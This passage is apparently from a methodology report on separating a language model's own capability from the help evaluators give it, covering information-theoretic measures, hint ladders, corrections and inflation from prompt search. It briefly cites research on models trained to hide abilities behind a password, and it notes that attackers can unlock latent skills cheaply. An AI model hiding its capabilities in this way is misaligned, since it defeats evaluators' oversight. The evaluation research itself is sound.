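One way to test whether a model already had an ability is to limit how much information training can add. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) did this by training only a few randomly chosen parameters. In the most favourable cases, training 10 to 100 parameters recovered half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent. At 16 bits each, a common precision, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. Nobody could teach a subject from scratch in 200 characters, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

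*Bits That Count* (2026) used EDL to measure the absorbed information directly, on tasks that included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. When the model already had an ability, a few bits in a single example were often enough to bring out a large part of its best performance. Teaching it a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more bits.

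These comparisons could mislead if the tasks that needed teaching were simply harder. Donoway and colleagues preview the experiment that best addresses this concern, in which they changed what the model knew and then measured the information it needed. After they taught it a related skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, a task that had looked like teaching looked like elicitation, and the information required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When they shuffled the labels, the EDL dropped to nearly zero, as expected. The models in this work had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

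The same experiments tested how much information an *adapter* can hold. An adapter is a small set of parameters that developers train while leaving most or all of the model unchanged. For teaching, adapters fell clearly behind full fine-tuning once they had to absorb more than about 1 bit per parameter. For elicitation, the threshold was only 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so an adapter learning a new skill may be running out of storage capacity. That limit can't explain why the elicitation threshold is so much lower, and Donoway and colleagues leave the reason open.

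An evaluator who measures only the rise in accuracy may credit the labels in a prompt with a benefit that came from something else. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* reports that putting a few examples with random labels into the prompt recovered between 53 and 93 per cent of the gap between a model's accuracy with no examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. Random labels carry no information about which answers are right, so most of the benefit on those datasets must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from showing the model what sort of answer to give.

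Selection can also substitute for training. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes a method that makes many random changes to a model's weights, keeps the versions that do best on the task and lets them vote on each answer. With large models, it is competitive with standard methods of further training. The random changes contain no information about the task, so all of that information enters through the choice of versions. Keeping 10 versions out of 1,000, for example, supplies at most about 78 bits. This fits the finding that a few bits can bring out a lot of capability, and it gives reason to doubt that picking the best of many attempts is neutral.

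It would be wrong to read a low EDL as proof of a latent ability.

A rule can be new to a model and still be simple enough to learn from one example. Whether the model already knew the rule or learned it from the example may hardly matter to a safety team, because an attacker can easily supply a handful of bits in either case. It matters more to anyone who wants to say where the skill came from.

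### Knowledge that the developer built in

EDL counts information only from the start of fine-tuning, when the system already contains a great deal of human knowledge. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill on a task says little about intelligence, because developers can raise it as far as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. One of his examples is ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Developers can see such puzzles in advance, work out the general solution themselves and write it into the code, in which case Chollet holds that they, rather than the program, have solved the test.

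He distinguishes two kinds of generalization. In *system-centric generalization*, a system handles a situation it has not encountered before. In *developer-aware generalization*, the situation is also new to the system's developer. Suppose the warehouse engineer adds a routine to the scaffold that lists every pair of processes sharing an order. On a new program with a new race condition, the model passes the system-centric test but fails the developer-aware one, because the engineer had foreseen this kind of fault and prepared for it.

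Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account the knowledge and experience it started with. Built-in knowledge therefore counts against the system's score. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in the form of a dialogue, doubts that intelligence comes down to efficient learning but accepts that prior knowledge can inflate performance on a task. An evaluator who wants to separate a model's contribution from a person's needs only this point of agreement.

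Subtracting the developer's knowledge is hard in practice. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the information a model holds about a task as the length of the shortest computer program that performs the task to a given standard without the model, minus the length of the shortest one that may use the model. But nobody knows the shortest program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate the difference directly.

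Even an exact figure would not separate what the developers put in deliberately from what the model picked up from its training text. Chollet's practical advice, which does not require calculating one, is that evaluators should use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. For the warehouse, a colleague would plant the faults after the engineer has finished the scaffold.

### The human share of a text

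Researchers who study AI-assisted writing have tried to put a number on the person's share of a finished product. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, calculate how improbable a text is according to a language model, first without the person's prompt and then with it. They call the two results I(y) and I(y|x), where y is the text and x the prompt. The human contribution is the proportion of the surprise that the prompt removes:

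φ = (I(y) − I(y|x)) / I(y)

If a poem costs 400 bits without the prompt and 300 with it, the person's share is 25 per cent.

To test the measure, Xie and colleagues took 2,000 items each from news articles, patent abstracts, paper abstracts and poems. They had models polish the full text, or write a new one from a summary, a title or (except for poems) a subject of a few words. The measured human share fell in that order. In real conversations, it was 92.86 per cent for one request to edit a text and 16.14 per cent for one request for creative writing.

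Three annotators also compared 1,500 pairs of texts, and their judgements matched the measure's ranking in 95.93 per cent of cases. The study's design made high agreement more likely, because the instructions told annotators to judge contribution as a ratio of information, as the measure itself does, and the researchers had left out pairs with close scores. Unprompted human judgement might not be a good standard either. *Value Over Language Model* (2026), which proposes another measure of original contribution, cites a survey in which knowledge workers consistently gave an AI less credit than a human partner for equivalent work.

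For an evaluator, the larger problem is that φ measures a share of the wording, not of the success. Suppose the model's repair and explanation take 2,000 bits to encode without any help, and the engineer's hint removes 3 of them. Her share is 0.15 per cent, although the repair would probably have failed without her. If she had pasted in a long customer complaint and the model had quoted it back, her share would have been much larger, even if the complaint was useless. Xie and colleagues also found that the share shrinks when the same title leads to a longer text. They warn that information is not the same as creativity, and that selecting and editing the output may itself be significant creative work.

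The measure is easy to distort when only the finished text is available. Xie and colleagues' version for this case estimates the smallest human contribution that could plausibly have led to the text. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) reports that adding eight IDs to the end of each document raised this kind of estimate from 0.356 to 0.679 on average. The IDs made up a minority of the text but accounted for about half of its surprise, because a language model can't predict them.

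Two sessions with very different amounts of human help can end in the same transcript. Unless every history that could have produced that transcript involves the same human contribution, no formula can recover the contribution from the transcript alone. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* adds that authenticated logs narrow the range of possible histories, while selectively exported logs widen it. The engineer's one-line write-up is an extremely selective export.

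### From training to a live conversation

EDL needs labelled examples from one source, weights that change, and fresh test questions, all of which the warehouse session lacks. The engineer has one fault, the model's weights stay fixed, and she chooses each message after seeing what the model has just done. Donoway and colleagues analyse only supervised fine-tuning, where the model trains on given answers, and say that even other kinds of training would need further work. One could still add up how surprising each message is to the model, as Alice does with the labels, but the total would include the engineer's typing errors, and there would be no test loss to subtract.

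Vergara-Browne and colleagues partly fill this gap with *task complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that brings a given model up to a given score. The program can contain a prompt, training data or new weights, so the measure puts all three on one scale. The researchers compress prompts and training data using the model's own predictions, so text adds fewer bits when the model predicts it better.

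Before adaptation, three models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2 per cent. Prompts did best among the shortest programs, training data among those of middle length, and new weights among the longest. Each length is an upper limit on the bits needed, since a shorter program may exist, and it excludes the work of finding the program.

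This supports comparing a prompt with fine-tuning, but it doesn't measure how much information the engineer's hint supplied. The 545 bytes have to work for every problem in the test, so they can't contain the answers, whereas her hint applies to one fault. Task complexity measures general adaptation and isn't meant to capture her contribution. Comparing success rates suits a live session better. It needs no access to the model's probabilities, and a replay test can supply the unaided rate by rerunning the session from just before the hint, though this takes many reruns for each message.

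By all these measures, the length of a message is a poor guide to its effect. If the engineer had sent 500 words of general debugging advice, which the model could have written itself, the model would probably still have succeeded once in 64 attempts. The words "race condition" raise its success rate to one in two. They help by ruling out possibilities that were still open, or by adding one that the model had left out.

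The number of bits in a hint depends on the probability the model had already assigned to what the hint reveals. A hint that the fault is a race condition carries 1 bit if the model gave race conditions a probability of 1/2, and 6 bits if it gave them 1/64. The same applies to yes-or-no answers. Suppose the model's question is whether the fault involves two copies of the billing routine, and it assigns that a probability of 1/8. A "yes" then carries 3 bits and a "no" only about 0.2. The average over both answers, weighted by their probabilities, can never exceed 1 bit. Donoway and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no label can be worth more than 1 bit because it can settle which of many rules applies, but this is true only of a surprising answer.

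A small amount of information can also improve many answers, which is why elicitation can need so little of it. If one example shows a model which of eight rules a whole task follows, it supplies 3 bits once and improves every later answer.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) describes models deliberately trained to have hidden abilities that a password reveals. If the password were one of a million equally likely strings, identifying it would take about 20 bits, far more than the 3 bits in the engineer's hint. Yet the password would contain nothing about any particular problem, and the ability it unlocked would be the model's own. The engineer can check which kind of message she sent by giving the model the same words for the other planted faults. A password would help with all of them, but "look for a race condition" would mislead the model whenever the fault was a rounding error.

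## Experiments that vary hints, subtasks and corrections

An evaluator can measure what a hint contributed by running the same model on the same tasks with and without it, and changing nothing else. Few researchers have made this comparison to divide credit between a person and a model. Most wanted to forecast the scores of larger models, shorten a model's reasoning or repair a faulty benchmark, but their results also show how much different kinds of help can raise a score.

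### Revealing part of a solution

Developers often predict how a large model will score on a test by training a series of small models and extrapolating from their scores. This fails on a hard test because the small models all score near zero, which leaves no trend to extrapolate. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by making easier versions of each test, in which hints help the model towards a correct solution. They call the amount of help the *hint level*, H, where H = 0 is the original test.

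They tried three methods. In *truncation*, the model sees the beginning of a written solution, so H = 0.3 reveals the first 30 per cent of it. In *masking*, the model sees the whole solution with random words blanked out, and H = 0.3 leaves 30 per cent of the words visible. *Logit mixing* changes how each token is chosen and adds nothing to the model's prompt. A language model gives every candidate token a score, called a logit. The researchers add the scores of a stronger "teacher" model, multiplied by H, and choose from the totals. H can go well above 1, where the teacher's scores almost entirely determine the answer.

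Truncating or masking a solution would be a poor test if the model could copy the final answer from it. For the two harder tests, the researchers had another model rewrite each solution so that it stopped before the last step. They then checked the rewritten solutions and found that the answer still appeared in 4 of 600 solutions to problems from an American school mathematics contest and 2 of 1,760 solutions to expert-level questions.

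With both text methods, accuracy rose smoothly with H for every model, and larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones at the same hint level. The most detailed evidence comes from Delphi, a series of models trained in the same way with very different amounts of computing power. On grade-school mathematics problems without hints, Delphi models scored close to zero until their training reached about 10²² arithmetic operations. When the models could see half the words of a masked solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7 per cent.

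The model also has to be able to use the help. Under truncation, Delphi models trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored at most 12 per cent even when shown the entire solution except the answer. A weak model may therefore fail even when an evaluator gives it nearly the whole solution, and when a hint works, the success is partly due to the model's ability to use it.

### Pricing a hint in computing power

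Hints and extra training both raise the score, so we can estimate how much of one would replace the other. Suppose a small model scores 30 per cent with 40 per cent of the words visible, and a model trained with ten times the computing power gets the same score with only 20 per cent visible. Showing the small model the extra 20 per cent of the words then has the same effect as the tenfold increase in training. Van Adrichem and colleagues plotted the combinations of hint level and model scale that gave equal accuracy and got roughly parallel diagonal lines, which means that a given increase in hints replaced about the same increase in scale at low and high scores.

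They summarised this pattern in a formula:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the model's scale, measured as the base-10 logarithm of its training operations or its number of parameters. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. L and A are the curve's lower and upper limits, and F is a floor for models that have not yet begun to improve. The three β values come from fitting the curve to the data. Scale and hints affect the result only through the sum β₁C + β₂H, so raising H by one unit has the same effect as raising C by β₂/β₁ units. If β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 5, raising H by 0.2 is equivalent to raising C by 0.5, which means about 3.2 times as much training.

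An evaluator could use the same idea to measure what her own hints are worth, even when a hint such as "look for a race condition" isn't a fraction of a written solution. She would give a small model her hints on a set of tasks, then find the larger model in the same family that gets the same score without them. The hints are worth however much more training the larger model had. For a safety team, this may be more useful than a figure in bits. If the hints are worth 3.2 times as much training, and the developer's next model will have ten times as much as the current one, the next model probably won't need the hints to reach the same score.

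The amount of training a hint can replace depends on how the hint reveals the solution. With masking, accuracy rose steadily as more of the solution was revealed, while truncation had little effect until most of the solution was visible. Revealing half the words may therefore replace a lot of training under one method and very little under the other. A likely reason is that the first half of a solution often restates the problem and sets up the notation, leaving the model to find the later steps. A random half includes words from every step, and language models are good at filling gaps. H is calculated by counting words or multiplying scores, and neither method measures how much of the difficulty the help removes.

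The same H can give two models different amounts of help. With logit mixing on the Qwen2.5 family, smaller models sometimes scored higher than larger ones because their logits favoured particular tokens less strongly, so the teacher's logits determined the output more often. At H = 1, when the model and the teacher had different top choices, the mixture favoured the teacher's choice 51 per cent of the time for the smallest model and 37 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model. Putting the model's and teacher's logits on the same scale partly fixed this.

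### What the forecasts add

Scores can rise smoothly as hints increase without measuring anything about the model. Van Adrichem and colleagues demonstrate this with a deliberately useless method, in which the model gets credit for the correct answer with probability H and otherwise answers as usual. If its unaided accuracy is a, its new accuracy is H + (1 − H)a. This rises linearly with H, but all models that score zero unaided get the same line. An evaluator who supplies the answer on some tasks produces the same kind of curve.

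Real hints separated models that looked equally bad without them, and this improved the forecasts. Across several model families and tests, hinted forecasts of the largest model's unhinted score had a median error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard forecast. When the researchers fitted both methods to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, the standard method predicted a score near 100 per cent for the largest model, which scored 12. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points. A forecast that used repeated attempts instead of hints also generally beat the standard method, but did worse than the hinted one.

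The forecasts can be unreliable because most of the model families contain only five or six models, and only Delphi was built for this purpose. Even for Delphi, with logit mixing, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points when the researchers used one training run at each size instead of several. An estimate of the help's value based on one small family could be just as unreliable.

### Smooth averages and erratic problems

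A model that solves a problem with some help may fail when given more. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) took one model's long reasoning on mathematics competition problems and split it at words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" or "hold on". They gave the first few pieces to a related model that normally answers more briefly, then tried longer and longer portions. On 68 to 75 per cent of the problems, the second model succeeded with one portion but failed with the next longer one at least once.

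The researchers conclude that a few crucial steps matter more than the length of the hint, and that additional text can distract the model. This is plausible because the reasoning includes false starts, and a portion might end partway through one. But their published procedure tests each portion only once. If the analysis did the same, chance could explain much of the pattern. A model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time at each of ten hint lengths would fail at least once on about 65 per cent of problems, so its results on those problems would look erratic even if no hint misled it.

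The procedure also records the shortest portion that works as the minimum hint the model needs, which is a form of selection. Given enough tries, even a weak model will probably succeed on one of them, and the evaluator will then credit whichever hint the model had on that try.

Erratic results on single problems are compatible with the smooth curves from Stanford. The table shows five invented problems, each tried once at five hint levels.

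| Problem | No hint | A quarter | Half | Three quarters | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Failed | Solved | Failed | Solved | Solved |
| B | Failed | Failed | Solved | Solved | Failed |
| C | Failed | Failed | Solved | Failed | Solved |
| D | Failed | Failed | Failed | Solved | Solved |
| E | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Solved |
| Number solved | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The total rises by one at each level, even though the model fails problems A, B and C at later levels after solving them. The average keeps rising as long as the model gains more problems than it loses at each level. An exchange rate can therefore measure the value of a type of hint across a whole test, but not the effect of the engineer's hint on one fault. To measure that effect, she has to run the model on that fault many times with and without the hint.

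*PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested hints that people had written for other people. Its puzzles come from a website where members post challenges they already know the answers to, sometimes with hints. The researchers ran two recent models on 255 puzzles, with and then without the hints. On the puzzles that had hints, removing them lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score by 10.5 points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 15.0.

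These percentages are based on few puzzles. GPT-6.1 Sol went from 21 to 17 correct out of 38, and Opus 5.5 went from 20 to 14 out of 40. Nearly all of the loss was on puzzles with two or more hints, where GPT-6.1 Sol got four fewer correct out of 17 and Opus 5.5 got five fewer out of 19. On puzzles with a single hint, GPT-6.1 Sol had no overall loss and Opus 5.5 got one fewer correct.

More than 200 puzzles in the set had no hints, so the models saw identical prompts both times, and the changes in their answers show how much results vary by chance. Average accuracy on these puzzles changed by at most 1.4 points, but 9 to 13 puzzles switched from right to wrong and a similar number switched the other way. At that rate, about four of the 40 hinted puzzles would switch by chance, counting both directions. A net loss of six is therefore fairly good evidence that the hints helped Opus 5.5, while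 a net loss of four is weaker evidence that they helped GPT-6.1 Sol.

Comparing hinted puzzles with unhinted ones would have wrongly suggested that hints hurt performance. With the hints in place, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 55.3 per cent of the hinted puzzles and 78.5 per cent of the others. The hinted puzzles were harder for it, perhaps because people add hints to puzzles that nobody is solving.

Older models also gained little from single hints. Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, gave seven models one hint for each of several hundred brainteasers, and most scores rose by a few points. On the 50 hardest mathematical brainteasers, hints raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 34 to 44 per cent but lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 46 to 36. Each change is only five puzzles, too few to conclude that hints generally help Gemini 2.5 Flash and hurt DeepSeek-V3.

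### Giving the model the subtasks

A benchmark can measure how much subtasks help a model by scoring the same task with and without them. *Cybench* (2024) did this with problems from hacking competitions, in which teams search a computer system for weaknesses. Without the subtasks, the best models of the time solved only problems that human teams had solved in 11 minutes or less. That limit is long out of date, but the design still works for harder problems.

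The guided score can include help other than decomposition. If the evaluator sends the next subtask only after the model has finished the current one, she also reveals that the model is on the right track. If she supplies the correct result of a failed step before moving on, she has done part of the task by hand. In the warehouse, she could separate these effects by sending the whole four-step plan at the start in one set of runs and one step at a time in another. In a third set, the model could write its own plan first. If its plan works as well as the engineer's, the benefit came from having a plan, which the model can write itself.

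Subtask scores also show where an unguided model goes wrong. If the model can find the two colliding places when given a script that triggers the double charge, but never writes that script itself, the engineer knows which ability is missing. She shouldn't count the completed subtasks as partial success at the whole task, because working out the steps was part of the task.

More recently, *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) examines benchmarks in which models have to add features to real software and pass hidden tests. Some tests call a function by a particular name that the model can't know, so it can write a working function and still fail because it chose a different name. Supplying the name corrects an unfair task statement, much like the repair that METR's rules allow for a "task bug". But a full list of the files, functions and classes in the reference solution also reveals how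 the programmer divided up the work.

The paper compares short and long lists on 131 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, one of these benchmarks. The short list contains only new names that the solution and the tests share, about 1.2 per task. The longest list contains about 17.2 items per task. Each entry gives the item's name, its type, where it goes and how to call it.

| Model | No list | Short list | Longest list |
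|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 58.8% | 69.5% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8.4% | 13.0% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 6.1% | 15.3% | 22.1% |

GPT 5.6 Luna solved 14 more tasks with the short list, and only another 4 with the longest list. It apparently needed the names but could usually organise the program itself. The two weaker models solved another 12 and 9 tasks with the longest list, so the author's design helped them more. Each model attempted each task only once, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

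Descriptions of what each part should do can reveal much more. For a function that chooses language settings, the full hint names the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to report. On 68 tasks where the short list wasn't empty, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 10.3 per cent with no help, 29.4 per cent with the list, and 72.1 per cent with both the list and the descriptions. Another model wrote the descriptions while looking at the reference solution, so the gain from adding them may reflect information from that solution as much as DeepSeek's ability.

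Even that gain depended on how the descriptions were presented. When the researchers arranged the same kinds of description differently, DeepSeek solved only 27.9 per cent of those tasks. GPT 5.6 Luna solved 57.4 per cent with this version, down from 73.5 per cent with the short list alone. The paper warns against directly comparing DeepSeek's two scores with descriptions, but the 44-point gap between them is large. An evaluator who changes both the content and the layout of a hint won't know which change affected the score.

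### Separating a correction from another attempt

A correction usually gives the model another attempt, the knowledge that its last one failed, and some information about the mistake. Another attempt alone often helps little. In *RefineBench* (2025), a set of 1,000 problems from 11 fields, most models barely improved when they revised their own answers over five turns without feedback, but most improved a great deal with it.

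*Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) tests how much it helps to tell a model what it got wrong. The task was to translate ordinary sentences into formal logic. After a wrong answer, models got further attempts with either specific corrections or a message saying only that the answer was wrong and asking for another try. Specific corrections produced accuracy 9.6 to 26.5 points higher across four models. An evaluator can easily copy this comparison, and should add a third group that gets another attempt without being told whether the last answer was right, to also measure how much it helps just to say that an answer is wrong.

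*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) reports that one method of revising answers won 73 per cent of Twenty Questions games with replies in ordinary language, but 19 per cent with replies that indicated only whether it had succeeded. The method and the game were the same, so most of its success depended on the content of the replies.

Some corrections do harm. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), six small models became more likely to repeat a failed command after seeing it in the transcript with its error message, mainly because they tended to copy the command itself. The way an evaluator delivers a correction also matters. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) tested models on logic puzzles, with feedback on every wrong entry. The models reached correct answers faster when the feedback changed their earlier response directly than when it arrived as a new message,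 perhaps because removing the mistake kept them from copying it. If the engineer edits the model's code instead of sending a message, she may be giving more help even if she conveys the same facts.

### Training on a critic's explanations

The person correcting a model may contribute knowledge of the answer or general skill at criticism. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a training experiment to separate the two. Small student models handled simulated airline and shop customers. A larger expert model reviewed every step, explained each mistake and wrote a better action. The researchers then trained the students to produce the explanation and the better action after their own mistakes. The students later took a test on different tasks, without critiques.

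The researchers varied what the expert had when it wrote its critiques. It could have detailed instructions on what counts as a mistake, privileged information such as the correct actions and the marking criteria, both, or neither. The table averages the results for three students, which completed 38.2 per cent of the test tasks before training.

| What the expert had | Tasks completed after training |
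|---|---|
| Neither | 44.5% |
| Detailed instructions | 45.5% |
| Privileged information | 50.3% |
| Both | 53.0% |

Removing the expert's privileged information lowered scores by 7.5 points, while removing the detailed instructions lowered them by 2.7. The instructions mattered most to the weakest student and made almost no difference to the strongest. When the expert had neither, students trained on the critiques still gained about 6 points, although they also trained on their own correct steps, which may account for part of the gain.

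In the same study, the expert model also improved from 65.1 to 69.4 per cent by learning from its own critiques of its work. The critic was no stronger than the model it critiqued, but it had access to the correct actions. A person with an answer key may similarly help a model a lot without being better than the model at the task. The warehouse engineer could write excellent corrections because she planted the fault, even if she would never have found it herself.

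This evidence applies only indirectly to live correction. In the experiment, information from many training tasks had to become a habit that helped on new ones, whereas a live correction changes the result of the current task. Privileged knowledge could easily matter more in that setting, since a correction like "the two routines collide here" solves much of the current fault, even though it doesn't help with later ones. The study didn't test this, so an evaluator can't use its figures to decide how many points to subtract for a correction. To work that out, she would need to have two people correct the same sessions under the same instructions, one with the answer key and one without it.

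### A ladder of hints written in advance

An evaluator can apply these lessons by writing a fixed ladder of hints, each giving a little more help than the last, before any model sees the tasks. She then reports the score at every rung. The table shows this for the twenty planted faults, with invented scores averaged over repeated runs. It describes only the hints for a race condition, but each fault needs its own.

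| Rung | What the model receives, besides the rungs above | Faults repaired, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The task statement, including any names that the hidden tests require | 11 |
| 1 | Advice that suits any fault: list the possible kinds of error and test each | 12 |
| 2 | The kind of fault: a race condition | 15 |
| 3 | The steps of a solution | 15 |
| 4 | The two places in the code that collide | 18 |
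| 5 | A full description of the repair in words | 19 |

The warehouse manager who wants to leave the model unsupervised should look at rung 0, or rung 1 if he puts the general advice into the scaffold. Someone who expects users to recognise a race condition should look at rung 2. No customer has the information given on the top rungs, but those rungs help to diagnose failures. If the model fails even at rung 5, it may be unable to carry out the repair, or the hidden tests may be broken.

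Existing research offers some help with writing the rungs. *Scaf-GRPO* (2025), a training method, uses hints that go from general knowledge to a plan and then to concrete steps. It checks, among other things, that each hint is accurate, gives as little help as necessary and differs clearly from the next. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* scores hints on whether the model could have found the information without the reference solution, how much of the solution they reveal, and how much they direct the model's actions. A second person could apply these checks before testing begins. Evaluators should not try several wordings and keep the one that scores best, because they would then be searching for prompts and would have to account for that effort separately.

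The alternative is to write hints during the session. *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes a test of this kind, in which reviewers later grade each hint on whether it dealt with a specific obstacle and whether it gave away more than necessary. Live hints fit the model's actual difficulty better and suit studies of how people work with models. But each model gets different help, rather than the identical wording of a fixed ladder, and a weak model may get more help because it fails more often.

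Every attempt should start in a fresh copy of the program, or the model may use what it learned on a lower rung. Limits on time and tokens should be the same for every attempt. The evaluator should run all the rungs even after a success, repeat each one several times and publish the results for each fault alongside the average. She can also give the model a hint for a different fault. If that raises the score as much as the correct hint does, the model may only have needed a prompt to reconsider.

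Corrections can't be part of the ladder because they depend on what the model has done. The evaluator can instead write a rule for them in advance, such as sending only "the tests still fail" after each failed repair. She would test this rule separately, starting from rung 0.

The main drawback is cost. Testing twenty faults at six rungs, with ten attempts at each, takes 1,200 runs, which is manageable for short tasks. But van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model, so the full ladder would cost at least $3.6 million. For such tasks, they suggest replaying part of a successful session and letting the model finish it. An evaluator could get three rungs without writing any hints by starting the model a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through a recorded success.

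## Counting the effort spent on prompts and scaffolds

An evaluator can raise a model's score without giving it hints by trying many general instructions or versions of the scaffold and reporting the best result. Her *elicitation budget* is the person-hours, trial runs, computing power and test items she uses in this search.

### Twenty prompts without a hint

Suppose the warehouse engineer wants to test a model on short programming questions. She writes 20 prompts of general advice, such as "work step by step" or "check the answer before sending it". Suppose also the wording makes no difference, so the model's true accuracy is 60 per cent with every prompt. She tests each prompt on its own set of 100 questions and reports the highest score.

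That score will be about 69 per cent. From luck alone, a score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and 60 + 1.87 × 4.9 ≈ 69. If she then tries the winning prompt on 100 new questions, she should expect 60 per cent again.

The extra nine points came from the answer key. The evaluator used it to mark the answers from 20 prompts, then used the marks to choose one prompt. Her choice carries up to log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information about which answers happened to be right. Reading the chosen prompt would not reveal this, because it is as general as the other 19.

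The inflation grows slowly as she tries more prompts, and a longer test reduces it.

| Prompts tried | Best score with 100 questions per prompt | Best score with 1,000 questions per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 66% | 62% |
| 20 | 69% | 63% |
| 100 | 72% | 64% |

Evaluators normally give every prompt the same questions, which also reduces the inflation. An easy set of questions then raises all 20 scores together, so a prompt can only win by luck on questions where the prompts get different results. If ρ is the correlation between two prompts' results on the same question, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a ρ of 0.75, the nine points fall to between four and five, and the best prompt appears to score about 65 per cent. With a ρ of 1, all the prompts succeed on the same questions and the search gains nothing. The choice of questions can still shift every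 score, but it is as likely to make them too low as too high.

Real prompts differ in quality, so a search also finds some true improvement. Suppose the true accuracies of the 20 prompts vary around 60 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points, about the same as the chance variation in each score. If each prompt is tested on separate questions, the winner will score about 73 per cent, but its true accuracy will be about 67. An evaluator who reports 73 overstates the model's accuracy by six points. An evaluator who picks a prompt at random will report 60 on average, seven points below what a diligent customer could get. Evaluators can avoid both errors by searching on one set of questions and scoring the winner once on another, as METR does with its development and test suites.

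### Prompts chosen with five examples

Researchers have reported that language models can learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, which they call *few-shot learning*. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected that many of these researchers had used far more examples to choose the wording of the prompt, so a model that supposedly learned from five examples might owe its score to hundreds.

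They tested what happens when the evaluator has only the five examples. They asked nine models, ranging from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, to complete facts such as a person's place of birth. There were 41 kinds of fact, with an average of 12 candidate prompts for each. To choose a prompt, the researchers hid each example in turn and measured the probability the model assigned to the hidden answer, given the other four. They also tried predicting each example from the ones before it, much as Alice does when she sends labels to Bob.

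The prompts they chose this way scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best prompt, which they had found using extra examples. This method closed only 20 to 40 per cent of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For most of the models, it beat a randomly chosen prompt about 56 per cent of the time. A small model with the best prompt often outperformed a larger one whose prompt the researchers had chosen using five examples. A comparison that mixed the two methods could therefore have ranked the models by how their prompts were chosen.

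Perez and colleagues conclude that earlier work had greatly overestimated few-shot ability. They therefore recommend comparing a tuned few-shot method with ordinary training on the same total number of examples, including those used for tuning. Their conclusion is right about learning from five examples, but it doesn't follow that the models lacked the ability. If the best prompt was really better, the model could do the task that well when given it. Five examples were too few to identify that prompt, but a customer with a thousand labelled examples could find it.

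### Performance on a given budget

A score can instead describe the whole search. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, borrow the term *winner's curse*, which economists use for auctions where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize. They distinguish how well the winning prompt did on the questions used to find it from how well someone should expect to do by repeating the search and using its result on new tasks. They write the expected result as a function of the tuning budget B:

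θ(B) = E[μ(W, â(B))]

Here â(B) is the prompt or other configuration that the search returns on budget B, W is a new task, and μ is the expected score of that configuration on that task. E is an average over new tasks, the examples the search might have used, and the search's random choices. Plotting θ against B gives a curve from which a buyer can read the value of θ at his own budget.

Estimating this curve directly would mean repeating the search many times. Zhang and colleagues propose a cheaper method, SIREN, which starts after the search has finished:

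1. Freeze a shortlist of the best configurations that the search found.
2. Take a pool of questions that the search never used, and split it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Score every shortlisted configuration on the scoring half, and turn the scores into weights, with higher scores getting more weight.
4. Score the same configurations on the held-out half, and average these new scores using the weights.
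5. Repeat with other random splits, ten in their experiments, and average the results.
6. Estimate the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the questions 2,000 times, allowing for each question's effect on both the weights and the held-out scores.

Within each split, no question is used both to set the weights and to compute the score, so the weights cannot be fitted directly to the answers used for scoring.

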